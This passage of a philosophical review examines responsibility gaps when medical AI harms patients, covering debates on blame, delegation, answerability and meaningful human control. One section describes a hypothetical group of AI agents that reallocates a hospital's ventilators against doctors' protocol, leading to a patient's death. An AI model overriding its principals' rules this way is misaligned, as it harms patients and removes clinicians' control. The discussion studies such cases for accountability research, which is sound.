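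One can also accept the conclusion without minding it much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think we can accept the same from AI if its makers have reduced the risks, both overall and for each person, as far as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge involves, whereas people still disagree about what it involves for AI.

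Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines one that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not have predicted this, the officer who sent it did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to answer for what they do. Unlike Matthias, he thinks we should do without the machines, because an army owes it to the people it kills to have someone who can answer for their deaths. His conclusion is harder to apply to medicine, where refusing to use a machine may also lead to deaths.

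### What can go missing besides blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci complain that Matthias writes about "responsibility" when his argument concerns only blame. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, and he described the culpability gap, in which harm occurs but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Their example is a crash involving a partly automated car. The driver, the car manufacturer, several software firms, the regulators and the other drivers whose data trained the system all contributed. The crash was avoidable, yet none of them individually could have predicted or prevented it. This can happen without any learning machine. Large bureaucracies and companies have long caused harm through many small contributions, which political theorists call "the problem of many hands". AI adds both contributors and opacity. People who can count on an excuse may take less care, and victims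 may find it harder to get compensation.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "moral accountability gap" narrowly, for cases in which AI leaves people unable to explain their actions to one another, as they are obliged to do in at least some circumstances. For example, a doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis to her patient because she cannot follow the system that suggested it. This can happen even when the diagnosis is right and nobody is harmed. Trade secrecy makes the gap worse because companies often hide even the parts of their systems that they understand.

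The public accountability gap concerns officials, who must explain themselves to citizens and face the consequences. Case officers in public agencies used to have considerable discretion, but much of it has moved to the people who write the software and prepare the data, often at private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of welfare systems in some US states, where contractors could not or would not explain the errors in their software. A public hospital that buys a system to rank patients for treatment could end up in the same position.

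Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and to serve the people whom a technology affects. A gap arises when people who have this duty don't realise it, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. For example, a manager at a technology company may believe that her products benefit the public and that reducing their side effects is somebody else's job.

Only the culpability gap follows from Matthias's argument. The manager is failing to meet a duty, so it is a stretch to group her with people who could not have done anything. Her case is also easier to address, since a company can train its managers and change what it rewards them for. Closing one gap may do little to close another. For example, a hospital that compensated every patient its software harmed might still be unable to tell any of them what went wrong.

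### The sepsis system

Habli and colleagues apply the two conditions of responsibility to the AI Clinician, which makes recommendations about fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. As of 2020, its developers had tested it only on past records, without anyone following its advice, so the harms they discuss were hypothetical.

A clinician would have the final say over every dose. Habli and colleagues accept that she meets both conditions for that decision, but they consider this account incomplete because she has handed over the interpretation of the data to the system. She cannot change how the system interprets the data once it has started, and she cannot be sure that its conclusions reflect her aims.

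The developers are not fully in control either, because they could not write down everything that matters in treating sepsis and left some of it out. For example, some fluid losses go unrecorded, which could lead the system to recommend more fluid for a waterlogged patient. The system also takes no account of the patient's earlier states, so it could recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose that would go against usual practice. It might act on a very strange blood result that a clinician might ignore as a probable laboratory error.

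The problem of knowledge begins before the system is switched on, because clinicians have no settled standard for judging a surprising recommendation. Doctors treat sepsis in different ways, nurses make their own adjustments from minute to minute, and ideas of best practice have been moving away from fluids and towards vasopressors. The system is also opaque, so a clinician cannot tell whether its recommendation reflects something she missed or leaves out something she can see.

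In the fluid example, a clinician who can see that her patient already has too much fluid knows enough to refuse the recommendation, and she is to blame if she gives more anyway. It is harder to say what she should be held responsible for when the recommendation is wrong and nothing at the bedside suggests it, so the example shows less about responsibility than it first appears to.

Habli and colleagues think this puts clinicians in a dilemma. They can take the time to form their own opinion, in which case the system adds little, or they can accept its advice blindly, in which case they have even less control and knowledge than before. This is Matthias's point about the pathologist, applied to a hospital with plenty of doctors. Sparrow makes a similar point about a fighter pilot whose computer marks the aircraft around him as friends or enemies. The pilot decides whether to fire, but he relies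 on the computer to identify what he is firing at.

A clinician can do something between redoing the system's work and following it blindly, such as checking a patient for swelling before giving more fluid. Such checks will catch only errors with visible signs, and they take time that a busy ward may not have.

Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved "robustly" fulfils the conditions for moral accountability, including the developers and safety engineers, whom they also want to bring into the assessment. This is more modest than the conclusion of Matthias, who writes as if people either have enough control to be responsible or don't. If control and knowledge come in degrees, as Habli and colleagues imply when they describe them as weakened, blame might too, and several people could each deserve a little of it.

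### Four gaps in the radiologist's case

Lang and colleagues identify their gaps by a different route, the principle that people can have a duty to do something only if it is possible for them to do it. Doctors ordinarily have duties to head off mistakes, to explain their diagnoses, to account for any harm they cause and to prevent it from happening again. With an opaque system, it is unclear whether anyone can fulfil them. The deferential radiologist's case contains all four gaps:

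| Gap | The duty in question | What happens in the radiologist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foreseeing when, where or for whom the system will err, and preventing the harm | Everyone knew that the system sometimes erred, but nobody knew that it would err on this X-ray |
| Explanatory | Telling the patient or family how and why the system reached its result | The radiologist can explain why he trusted the system, but not why it classed the tumour as benign |
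| Retrospective accountability | Answering and making amends for the harm afterwards | The patient has died, and everyone whom the family might blame has a good excuse |
| Corrective | Preventing the same error from happening again | Nobody can tell what led the system to misread this tumour, or give it an explicit rule for the next one |

The explanatory gap is the most convincing of the four. It also affects patients whom the system diagnoses correctly. Lang and colleagues cite Ryan Felder's argument that the gap can violate a patient's right to informed consent, if that right includes having the diagnosis explained on request.

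The anticipatory gap looks smaller in this case because the radiologist suspected cancer, so there was a warning about this patient. If the hospital had required a biopsy or a second reader whenever the doctor and the system disagreed, it would probably have caught the error. Such a rule would lead to more unnecessary biopsies, and the hospital might reasonably decide against it, but it would then have made a choice it could explain to the family.

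Lang and colleagues overstate the corrective gap. The makers cannot directly rewrite the network's rule about tumours, but they can add this X-ray and others like it to the training examples, retrain the network and measure whether it does better. Lang and colleagues want developers to use errors in this way. The makers still cannot promise that the system will read the next similar tumour correctly, though no radiologist could promise that either.

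Lang and colleagues say that the radiologist still has whatever ordinary responsibility falls outside the gaps, including his duties as someone working alongside the system. They reject only the idea that he should bear all the responsibility because the software can bear none.

### What survives for locked models

Matthias's most alarming claims concern machines that keep changing while people use them, but most clinical products do not change in use. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after release, reports that the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and that such devices are generally locked once cleared or authorised. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that China's regulator does not allow them to learn in use.

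Makers can still update a locked product, but they decide when and must test the new version. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how makers in the United States can agree with the regulator in advance on which changes they may make and how they will check them. The makers of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, used such a plan, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes its conditions. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out, in patients whose data had not been used to train it. The makers also had to check that it did not do worse for any subgroup. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that most makers of AI devices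 do not use these plans.

For products like these, much of premise 2 is false. The makers decide whether the model changes, and the software does not experiment on anyone. This is true even of the AI Clinician in the form that Habli and colleagues describe. Its developers used reinforcement learning, which Matthias thought would remove the distinction between training and use, but the system learned from the records of past patients.

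Neural networks are still opaque, and they still make errors that nobody can foresee. The argument therefore depends much more on what people could know than on what they could control. This weakens it, because avoidable ignorance is no excuse, and a maker can find out a great deal about a model that doesn't change.

In Matthias's own medical example, it makes no difference whether the lung-cancer program learns anything after it reaches the village. The program's errors are of a kind that its designers expected and disclosed.

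But a locked model can also have an operating manual, in which the maker could state how often the system misses a cancer and which kinds of image it reads badly. A hospital that studied the manual and then switched the system on would seem to accept responsibility much as the owner of a candle does. Matthias denies that an error rate is enough, because it doesn't rule out an error in a particular case. But the leaflet that comes with a drug also gives only the frequency of side effects, and few people think that prescribing drugs creates a responsibility gap.

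Even a locked model can become less accurate when a hospital gets a new scanner or its mix of patients changes. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot pick up a gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event. Matthias was right that some of a maker's control over a machine can pass to the machine's surroundings, and here that happens without any change in the model's weights. But this does little to excuse makers, since they could discover the decline by monitoring their product's performance.

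### Where agents fit his description better

Matthias's account fits better when software takes actions. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes agents that can write to medical records, start clinical tasks and use outside services. Such an agent can act without its maker seeing what it does, and if it has a memory, its behaviour can still change after its model is locked.

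Linking several agents makes prediction harder still. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, cite research on medical systems built from agents that rarely made things up on their own. When the agents were linked, the rate approached 14%, because errors early in the chain led to inventions further along. A professor of medicine told the researchers that he had asked one system which clinical trials a patient was eligible for. For the same patient, it sometimes listed four trials and sometimes none, behavior that would be hard to describe in an operating manual.

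Yet Aránguiz Dias and colleagues mainly found that hospitals hardly let such systems act. They interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025, and nearly all said that a human still oversees current systems. One interviewee put the systems' autonomy at 0%. The sample leaned towards people with technical backgrounds and included few frontline clinicians, and the team did not watch anyone at work.

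Aránguiz Dias and colleagues nevertheless found what they call an accountability vacuum, in which responsibility is spread so thinly that in effect nobody has it. They argue that because their interviewees could not agree on what "agentic" means, each group can place responsibility elsewhere. Developers say they have only made a tool. Hospitals point to the sellers' claims that it can work independently. Clinicians are liable whether or not they follow its advice.

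This gap exists because the groups describe the same product in whatever way suits them. Nobody has lost control of a machine, so the gap has little to do with Matthias's premises. It is closer to the My Lai case, where everyone in the chain of command had an excuse. Hospitals and suppliers could close much of the gap with a contract that states what the software may do and who is responsible for it. Such a contract would not help with a system whose behaviour nobody can foresee.

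The finding about oversight may soon be out of date. In Utah's prescription pilot, no doctor needs to approve each renewal after the first stage. The task is narrow, but a patient who receives the wrong renewal could be in the situation Matthias described, where no clinician made the decision and the maker was not watching.

The survey of healthcare agents recommends keeping recommendation, authorisation and execution separate, with a licensed clinician responsible for what they approve. Clinicians seem to expect a similar arrangement. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany, who expected to delegate actions to agents but not responsibility, and to spend more time monitoring and checking. These were mostly expectations about systems they had not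 yet used. If they are right, Habli and colleagues' dilemma will get worse, because clinicians will have to answer for steps they neither took nor saw.

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, give the argument a mathematical form. They imagine a group of agents that reallocates a hospital's ventilators according to its own forecasts, against the doctors' protocol, and a patient who dies as a result. They set four conditions for any scheme that assigns responsibility to individuals:

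1. Nobody is responsible for an outcome that they did not help to cause.
2. Nobody's share of responsibility is greater than their ability to predict the outcome.
3. At least one party has a share that is more than trivial.
4. The shares add up to the whole.

They prove that no scheme can meet all four if people and AI agents influence each other in a loop and the agents are independent enough. They measure independence from 0 to 1 by multiplying two scores, one for how far an agent acts outside what people would approve and one for how far its beliefs differ from what its supervisor could know. The threshold is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members in the smallest loop, so for one doctor and one agent it is one half. In outline, if an agent's independence is a, nobody in the loop can have a share greater than 1 − a. The shares then add up to at most n(1 − a), which is less than 1 when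 a is greater than 1 − 1/n. More oversight helps only if it makes the agents less independent.

The proof holds within their model, but it does not show that any hospital has crossed the threshold, and the 3,000 groups they used to test their predictions were simulated. Its importance for responsibility depends on whether we accept the conditions. Matthias would presumably accept that people's responsibility cannot exceed what they could predict. He does not need the condition that the shares must add up to the whole, since he thinks that nobody is responsible when the vehicle on Mars falls into a hole, and that nothing is wrong with that. People who believe that somebody must always answer for a patient's death will want to keep that condition, so they will have to accept that people can be responsible for more than they could predict.

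## The view that some person is always responsible

Other philosophers reject Matthias's conclusion as premature. People are always involved when a machine harms a patient, and on this view at least one of them is responsible, even if nobody could have predicted that particular harm. Lang and colleagues, who disagree, call such critics "responsibility gap deniers" and divide them into two groups. Some trace the harm back through the people who helped to cause it until they reach someone who can bear the responsibility. Others compare what each person did with the accepted standards of their work. If everyone met those standards, this second group concludes that nobody did wrong and no responsibility is left to assign, whereas the first would still hold someone responsible.

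### Handing a task to a machine

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that whoever chooses to delegate a task to a machine remains responsible for the result. In one of his examples, hospital staff who have to share out scarce resources use an AI system to run a lottery weighted for fairness. In his view, they are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a dartboard with the same weighting.

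Di Nucci's book *The Control Paradox* discusses why people often hand a task to a machine to gain more control over the result, and then fear that they have lost control by doing so. For example, a hospital may buy software to read X-rays so that it misses fewer tumours. If the software works, the hospital gains the control it wanted, over how many tumours it misses, but has less control over how each X-ray is read. Matthias writes mostly about the second kind of control.

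Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, in *Ethics of medical AI*, apply the idea to IBM's Watson for Oncology and ask exactly what doctors hand over to it. Officially, Watson only supports doctors' decisions. But it does so by ranking the possible treatments, so doctors can gradually move from consulting it to obeying it.

Di Nucci and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for delegating. Strategic delegation means giving a task to someone who will do it better, such as a plumber. Economic delegation means giving a task away to save time or money, such as by hiring a cleaner. They think only a strategic reason could justify letting Watson choose treatments, because patients want the best recommendation, not the cheapest.

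The early evidence for Watson was how often it agreed with oncologists. One study, with funding from IBM, found agreement in 96.4% of lung cancer cases and 81% of colon cancer cases. Another, with IBM employees among its authors, found 83% agreement overall. Both counted a case as agreement even if Watson had listed the doctors' choice only as a treatment to consider. Agreement with doctors cannot show that Watson is better than they are. If a hospital let Watson choose treatments because of these figures, that would be an ordinary mistake, and it would be easy to trace to the people who made it.

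The deferential radiologist made no such mistake. Lang and colleagues point out that the hospital in the lottery example had already decided how to share out its resources and handed over only the labour, whereas the radiologist used the system's opinion to decide what to do. His decision helped to cause the death, but that does not by itself make him blameworthy, and in practice whole committees may contribute to a decision like his. They also suspect that he is being blamed by elimination, on the reasoning that he and the system reached the diagnosis together and the system cannot bear any blame, so he must bear all of it, even though working with someone else is usually a reason to blame a person less.

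This seems right, at least about blame. A consultant who lets a competent junior doctor read a scan does not take on all the blame for the junior's mistake. Di Nucci needs to explain why the junior's share of the blame should go to the consultant if the hospital replaces the junior with software.

### Pressing the start button

Calderonio (2025) argues in *The Start Button Problem* that when an official delegates a function to a colleague, responsibility passes along with the power because the colleague accepts the task. Because a program can neither accept nor refuse a task, Calderonio thinks switching it on is closer to activation than delegation and passes no responsibility to it.

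Calderonio imagines a car factory that needs a person only to press the start button. On one run, the robots find that a part is missing and make a substitute out of other parts, so the finished car differs from the design. He concedes that it "may be too much" to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible if this causes harm. But he denies that the robots decided anything, because they were only running a program that allowed them to adapt.

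One objection is that people respond to triggers too. Calderonio answers that someone whose alarm goes off can stay in bed, whereas the factory must respond when its button is pressed. Sparrow argued that programmers are no more responsible for an autonomous machine than parents are for children who have left their care. Calderonio accepts that this is probably true of programmers, but argues that a program never leaves its users' care, because it always needs someone to start it and give it a purpose. Users therefore keep control, though it may now consist of a single act. Calderonio concludes that an officer who activates an autonomous weapon can deserve blame if it kills the wrong person, because he had a choice and could foresee that the weapon might make mistakes.

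The argument relies heavily on the fact that nothing would have happened if nobody had pressed the button. That is a fact about causes, so Lang and colleagues' reply to Di Nucci applies here too. A patient who asks prescription software for a renewal starts the process, but nobody would blame her for a wrong dose. Blame must depend on how much the person at the button could foresee. The officer could foresee that the weapon would sometimes make mistakes, but philosophers disagree about whether such general knowledge is enough for blame. Calderonio also doesn't explain why the officer's position is worse than that of the person in the factory. Elsewhere he makes the more modest claim that his reasoning may narrow the gap "even if not entirely close it", which seems about right.

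### Choosing a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, is more exact about what the person in charge controls. He imagines a drone with orders to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. It bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give that meets two conditions:

1. If she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
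2. If she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

By this test, she did not control the bombing of these soldiers, because in some similar situations the drone would have chosen another target or none. She did control what Himmelreich calls a "probabilistic outcome", in which the drone goes out and bombs either something or nothing. He thinks this is enough control to make her responsible for taking the risk. He compares her to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer is not excused by being unable to control which captive dies.

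The killer meant harm and the commander did not, so Himmelreich adds a case with good intentions. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber who will otherwise die. Everyone knows the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger are killed. The team head has to answer for the decision, and perhaps apologise, but deserves blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless.

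Controlling Himmelreich's probabilistic outcome means little more than controlling whether the drone goes out, because every drone that goes out bombs either something or nothing. His view is therefore close to Calderonio's. He also sets aside what the commander knew, but the case for a gap with locked clinical models rests mainly on what people could not know.

A footnote limits Himmelreich's claim to cases in which using the weapon risks harm and not using it doesn't. Medicine is rarely like that. The radiologist would also have taken a risk, probably a bigger one, by ignoring the system. But the climber would have died without a rescue attempt, so Himmelreich presumably thinks that people must answer for their choice even when every option is risky. If so, the radiologist has to answer for deferring but does not deserve blame for it.

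### Ordinary fault

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when responsibility gaps occur, without denying that they may exist. He counts something as a gap only if a system's operational independence, which he calls autonomy, makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did.

Königs then describes an engineer who builds a vehicle that she can neither control nor predict once it has set off. She does not try to find out what might go wrong, and the vehicle injures bystanders. However independent the vehicle was, she is to blame because she should have done more to foresee and limit the danger. An engineer who knew the risk was high, or who wanted people to get hurt, would be even more clearly to blame. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Königs challenges his opponents to describe behaviour that would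 be blameworthy if an ordinary machine did the damage but not if an autonomous one did. He thinks nobody has done this.

Königs also does not think that gaps would matter much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on an excuse will take less care. Königs replies that careless people would not have that excuse, so blame, punishment and demands for compensation would still deter them. He adds that it may be fair to make people pay for damage even if they are not to blame for it.

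The radiologist's case seems to be what Königs is asking for, since everyone took reasonable care and the patient still died. But it doesn't quite fit his definition, because the radiologist's excuse comes more from the system's record than from its independence. Nobody would have blamed him either if he had relied on a good laboratory test with a known error rate. Königs could call the death bad luck, while Lang and colleagues would still call it a gap, because they do not require the system's independence to be the reason nobody is to blame.

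Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This part of the dispute is mostly about words. Königs had already considered this use of the term, and he says that if a gap is a problem by definition, then his claim is that there are no gaps.

The argument about deterrence is more open to question, because it works only if people can tell who was careless. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) cites a warning that opaque systems make it almost impossible to prove afterwards which wrongful action led to the damage. If so, careless makers might escape blame because nobody could show that their carelessness made a difference. That would not be a gap in Königs's sense, since the makers would still deserve blame, but they would have little more reason to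 take care than if they did not deserve it.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that a responsibility gap exists. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning as a dilemma in which neither case leaves a gap. If people can trace the harm to a person, they can hold that person responsible. If they cannot, and the machine cannot appropriately be blamed either, then the demand to hold somebody responsible is unfounded.

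Tigard thinks existing moral practices are adequate for dealing with harms involving technology. People can take measures against the designers, programmers or users, and try to make the technology behave better in future. He does not regard opacity as a special excuse, because human decisions are often opaque too. A doctor with an unconscious bias may be unable to give the real reason for her decision, but she still has to answer for it.

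In the second half of his dilemma, Tigard concedes most of Matthias's point. He accepts that someone may be harmed when nobody can fairly be blamed, and denies only that anyone is entitled to expect more. *Mele's Digital Zygote* objects to the practical side of Tigard's view, on the grounds that measures against designers are hard to match to the harm their network did, and that debugging a network afterwards does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

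*Find the Gap* accepts Tigard's point that people hold one another responsible despite frequent gaps in knowledge and control, but argues that he does not say what justifies these practices. It proposes that they are justified because they help make people more responsible. This might justify blaming makers who had little control, if the blame led them to take more care. But Matthias asked whether they deserved the blame, and whether they later took more care would not settle that.

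### What clinicians already owe their patients

Alberto Giubilini takes no side on whether gaps exist. In *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, he argues that each side of the debate relies on a view about what doctors owed their patients before AI.

He borrows the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's account of answerability. Under this account, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to prevent it, even if they are not to blame. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own owes the family an explanation and an apology. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes nothing, because people have no duty to guard against vases behind doors.

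Doctors are like the driver because their profession requires them to protect patients from harm. A doctor who misses a skin cancer has to explain why, and so does one who relied on software that missed it. She can say that the software was more accurate than she was, and this may be a good answer. Giubilini concludes that people who deny the gap must mean that doctors owe such answers, whether or not they are to blame.

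People who believe in the gap must think that doctors owe their patients more than the most accurate tool available. For example, doctors might have to guarantee a minimum level of accuracy that the software doesn't reach. They might then need more time and better equipment for each patient, which the health system would have to provide.

*Responsibility Beyond the Black Box* (Große 2026), a reply by a medical student, applies this to cardiology. Große's supervisor told her that she might be among the last students to properly learn auscultation, or listening to a patient's heart, because AI stethoscopes would increasingly do it. She had suspected that doctors could not be responsible for results they did not understand. After reading Giubilini, she thinks that a doctor can justify relying on such a stethoscope by pointing to its tested reliability. If it misclassifies a heart murmur, the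 mistake does not reflect badly on the doctor's character, but the doctor still has to answer to the patient.

Große goes further than Giubilini in holding institutions accountable. If medical schools teach less auscultation because AI can do it, she thinks the system that made this choice is responsible for the resulting risks. This is fair to young doctors, who could hardly be at fault for missing a murmur nobody had taught them to recognise. But a medical school makes such decisions through committees over many years, so it may be hard to find anyone who will take responsibility for them.

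Giubilini's account explains why the radiologist cannot simply tell the family that the computer got it wrong. But it leaves the explanatory gap open, because he still cannot tell them why the computer made the mistake.

### Relying on others to do their part

Verdicchio and Perin divide responsibility among everyone involved. They want designers, manufacturers, distributors and users to have specific duties of "due diligence", which include assessing a system's risks beforehand and monitoring it in use. To judge who has failed, they use the "principle of confidence", which says that each person in a shared activity may assume the others are doing their part. A surgeon, for example, doesn't have to keep checking on the rest of the team. But if there are clear signs that someone is failing, she can no longer assume this and has to act.

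On this principle, a doctor may trust a system whose designers have tested and certified it. She has to question it if she is using it outside its certification, has serious and concrete doubts about its reliability, or gets results that differ markedly from what she is used to.

If she had no such warning, the fault may lie with one of many other people. Verdicchio and Perin describe software that looks for malformations in the corpus callosum, the band of tissue that joins the two halves of the brain. It might miss one because the scanner was faulty, because another program processed the image badly, or because the researchers left out the feature that mattered. In a neural network, the cause could also be the settings its trainers chose or a lack of similar cases in the training data. Investigators who checked each of these might well find somebody who had not done their part.

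But Verdicchio and Perin largely withdraw the principle for opaque systems. A doctor often cannot see that an output is wrong unless she checks it, and the principle was supposed to spare her from checking. They call it "imprudent" to rely on confidence with such systems and suggest that she make her own diagnosis whether or not anything looks wrong. If the system is more accurate than she is, this could leave her patients worse off. Verdicchio and Perin reject black-box medicine because doctors are responsible for their patients, who have a right to an explanation and a right to refuse treatment. They do not claim that doctors are more reliable than software.

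Lang and colleagues object more generally that arguments from accepted standards assume what they need to prove, which is that meeting the standard is morally enough. Factories, for example, accept a certain share of defective goods, and the FDA sets limits of this kind for surgical gloves. One could similarly argue that if it is acceptable for 2.5% of a system's diagnoses to be wrong, nobody has wronged the patients who receive those wrong diagnoses. One could also argue that a doctor who met her profession's standard of care did nothing wrong. Lang and colleagues' objection applies to both arguments.

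Critics are right that a profession can set its standard too low. But this doesn't show that any particular standard is too low, and a critic should be able to suggest a better one. In the radiologist's case, an obvious choice is a rule requiring a second reader for disagreements. If that rule would have saved many patients at little cost, the hospital may be at fault for not having it, even if no other hospital had one.

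### Whom the arguments name in the radiologist's case

All these arguments are supposed to show that people remain responsible, but they do not agree on which people:

| Argument | Who is responsible for the missed tumour | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The radiologist, or the managers who brought in the system | Handing over the judgement |
| The start button | Whoever set the system running | Activating something that might make mistakes |
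| Ordinary fault | Nobody is to blame unless someone was careless, though Himmelreich would make whoever chose the risk answer for it | Carelessness, or the choice of risk |
| Professional duty | The radiologist, and perhaps the health system | Explaining why the patient came to harm |
| Confidence | The radiologist if he had clear signs of failure, and otherwise anyone else who neglected a duty | Ignoring the signs, or neglecting the duty |

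The argument from delegation is ambiguous because both the managers and the radiologist delegated something. The managers brought in the system to help read X-rays, and the radiologist let it decide this case. Looking for whoever started the system may lead to someone even further from the patient. If the software reads every X-ray as soon as it arrives, the last person to switch it on may have been a technician who installed an update months earlier. It would be absurd to blame the technician for the death, so defenders of the argument need to say which of these people they mean.

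Under the principle of confidence, whether the radiologist was right to defer depends on whether his own suspicion was a clear sign that the system was failing. If it was, he should not have deferred. But then he would have to overrule the system whenever he disagreed with it, and it could never correct him. If his suspicion was not a clear sign, the original principle entitled him to rely on the system. The stricter rule for opaque systems would have required him to make his own diagnosis, and he would presumably have recommended a biopsy. Verdicchio and Perin's proposals could therefore be used either to excuse him or to blame him.

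Kiener (2025) thinks that the real challenge is "responsibility abundance", in which many people are responsible for the same harm. If so, several rows of the table could be true at once. The radiologist could owe the family an explanation for deferring, and the managers could owe them one for having no rule about disagreements. But many people could have to answer for the death without any of them being to blame.

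Suppose the makers knew that their system often misread X-rays from older machines like this hospital's, and told nobody. Königs would blame the makers, and so would Verdicchio and Perin, since the makers had neglected a duty that the radiologist was relying on them to fulfil. But the makers' silence would not change who delegated the judgement or who switched the system on, so under the two arguments based on those acts, the same people would be responsible as before, even though the makers were plainly at fault.

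## The view that a different kind of control is enough

The arguments from delegation and the start button concern who is responsible after harm has happened. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask how people should design a machine and organise the work around it, before any harm occurs, so that somebody can fairly answer for what it does. Like Matthias, they think responsibility requires control, though not control over each output.

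The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners demanded that humans keep control of decisions to use lethal force. This won wide support, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. Putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may only press a button when a light comes on, or may not know what the machine can do.

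### From guidance control to machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their theory on Fischer and Ravizza's concept of guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A process responds to reasons if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. For example, a man with agoraphobia sees someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He accepts that he ought to help, but his fear keeps him indoors. He lacks guidance control because the process that keeps him there does not respond to a reason he accepts.

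A person owns the process if she has taken responsibility for it. She believes, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that she is relying on chance, so she cannot blame the coin. Someone who acts because she was brainwashed does not own the process in this way.

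Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that when people act through a machine, the machine is part of the process. They turn responsiveness to reasons into a condition called tracking, and ownership of the process into one called tracing.

In the original theory, one person has to meet both conditions, whereas in the extended theory a machine may respond to one person's reasons while somebody else understands it. A machine can therefore be under meaningful human control even if no single person has guidance control over what it does. Dividing the conditions between people makes them easier to meet in a hospital, where many people contribute to each decision, but it also makes it less obvious that anyone is responsible once they are met.

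### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. "System" here includes the people who work with the machine. The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For software that flags a disease, it requires two things:

1. If the patient had the disease, the software would flag it.
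2. If the patient did not have the disease, the software would not flag it.

Both have to hold in a variety of circumstances, including new ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It made no mistakes, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures were standing in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the background and not the animal. They accept that a probabilistic system can qualify without being perfect, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for a particular purpose.

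Tracking requires a system to respond to facts, and also to change its behaviour if the people whose reasons count come to have different reasons.

A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, its possible effects, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from the idea that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as with Aristotle's drunken offenders. Van den Hoven applies the idea to pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot cannot examine the system at that moment, so he should check beforehand, or have someone check for him, that it will let him do what he ought. Its designers have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult.

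### An emergency department's queue

Suppose the invented software from earlier, which ranks waiting emergency patients by risk, learned from old records to predict which patients would need intensive care within a day, and did well on records not used in its training. In those records, nurses had usually ordered a lactate test when they suspected sepsis. The software learned to rank patients higher if someone had ordered the test, so the order plays the same part as the snow. The ranking is good on a quiet day, but one busy night nobody has time to order the test for a man with early sepsis, and he stays near the bottom of the list as he gets worse.

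The makers could retrain the network without the test orders, or the hospital could leave the software alone and have a nurse check everyone in the waiting room each hour and move up anyone who has deteriorated. Either might be enough, because tracking applies to the staff and the software together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about self-driving cars. If the cars cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city could put the two in separate lanes. The hospital controls the queue by deciding what the ranking should respond to and when staff should depart from it, so nobody has to approve each patient's place.

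Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition does not settle whose reasons the ranking should track. The doctor wants to see the sickest patients first, the managers want to meet a target for waiting times, and a woman with advanced cancer wants pain relief and then to go home, without intensive care. The relevant reasons may belong to operators, designers, legislators or others, and choosing between them is a moral question.

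Their discussion of cars suggests part of an answer. They think a self-driving car should obey society's traffic rules, and possibly not the driver's own idea of them. The order of a queue is also a matter of fairness between strangers, so it seems right for the ranking to follow triage rules that the profession and the public can inspect. When the woman's turn comes, her own reasons should decide which available treatment she gets. The managers' target should count only as far as it helps patients.

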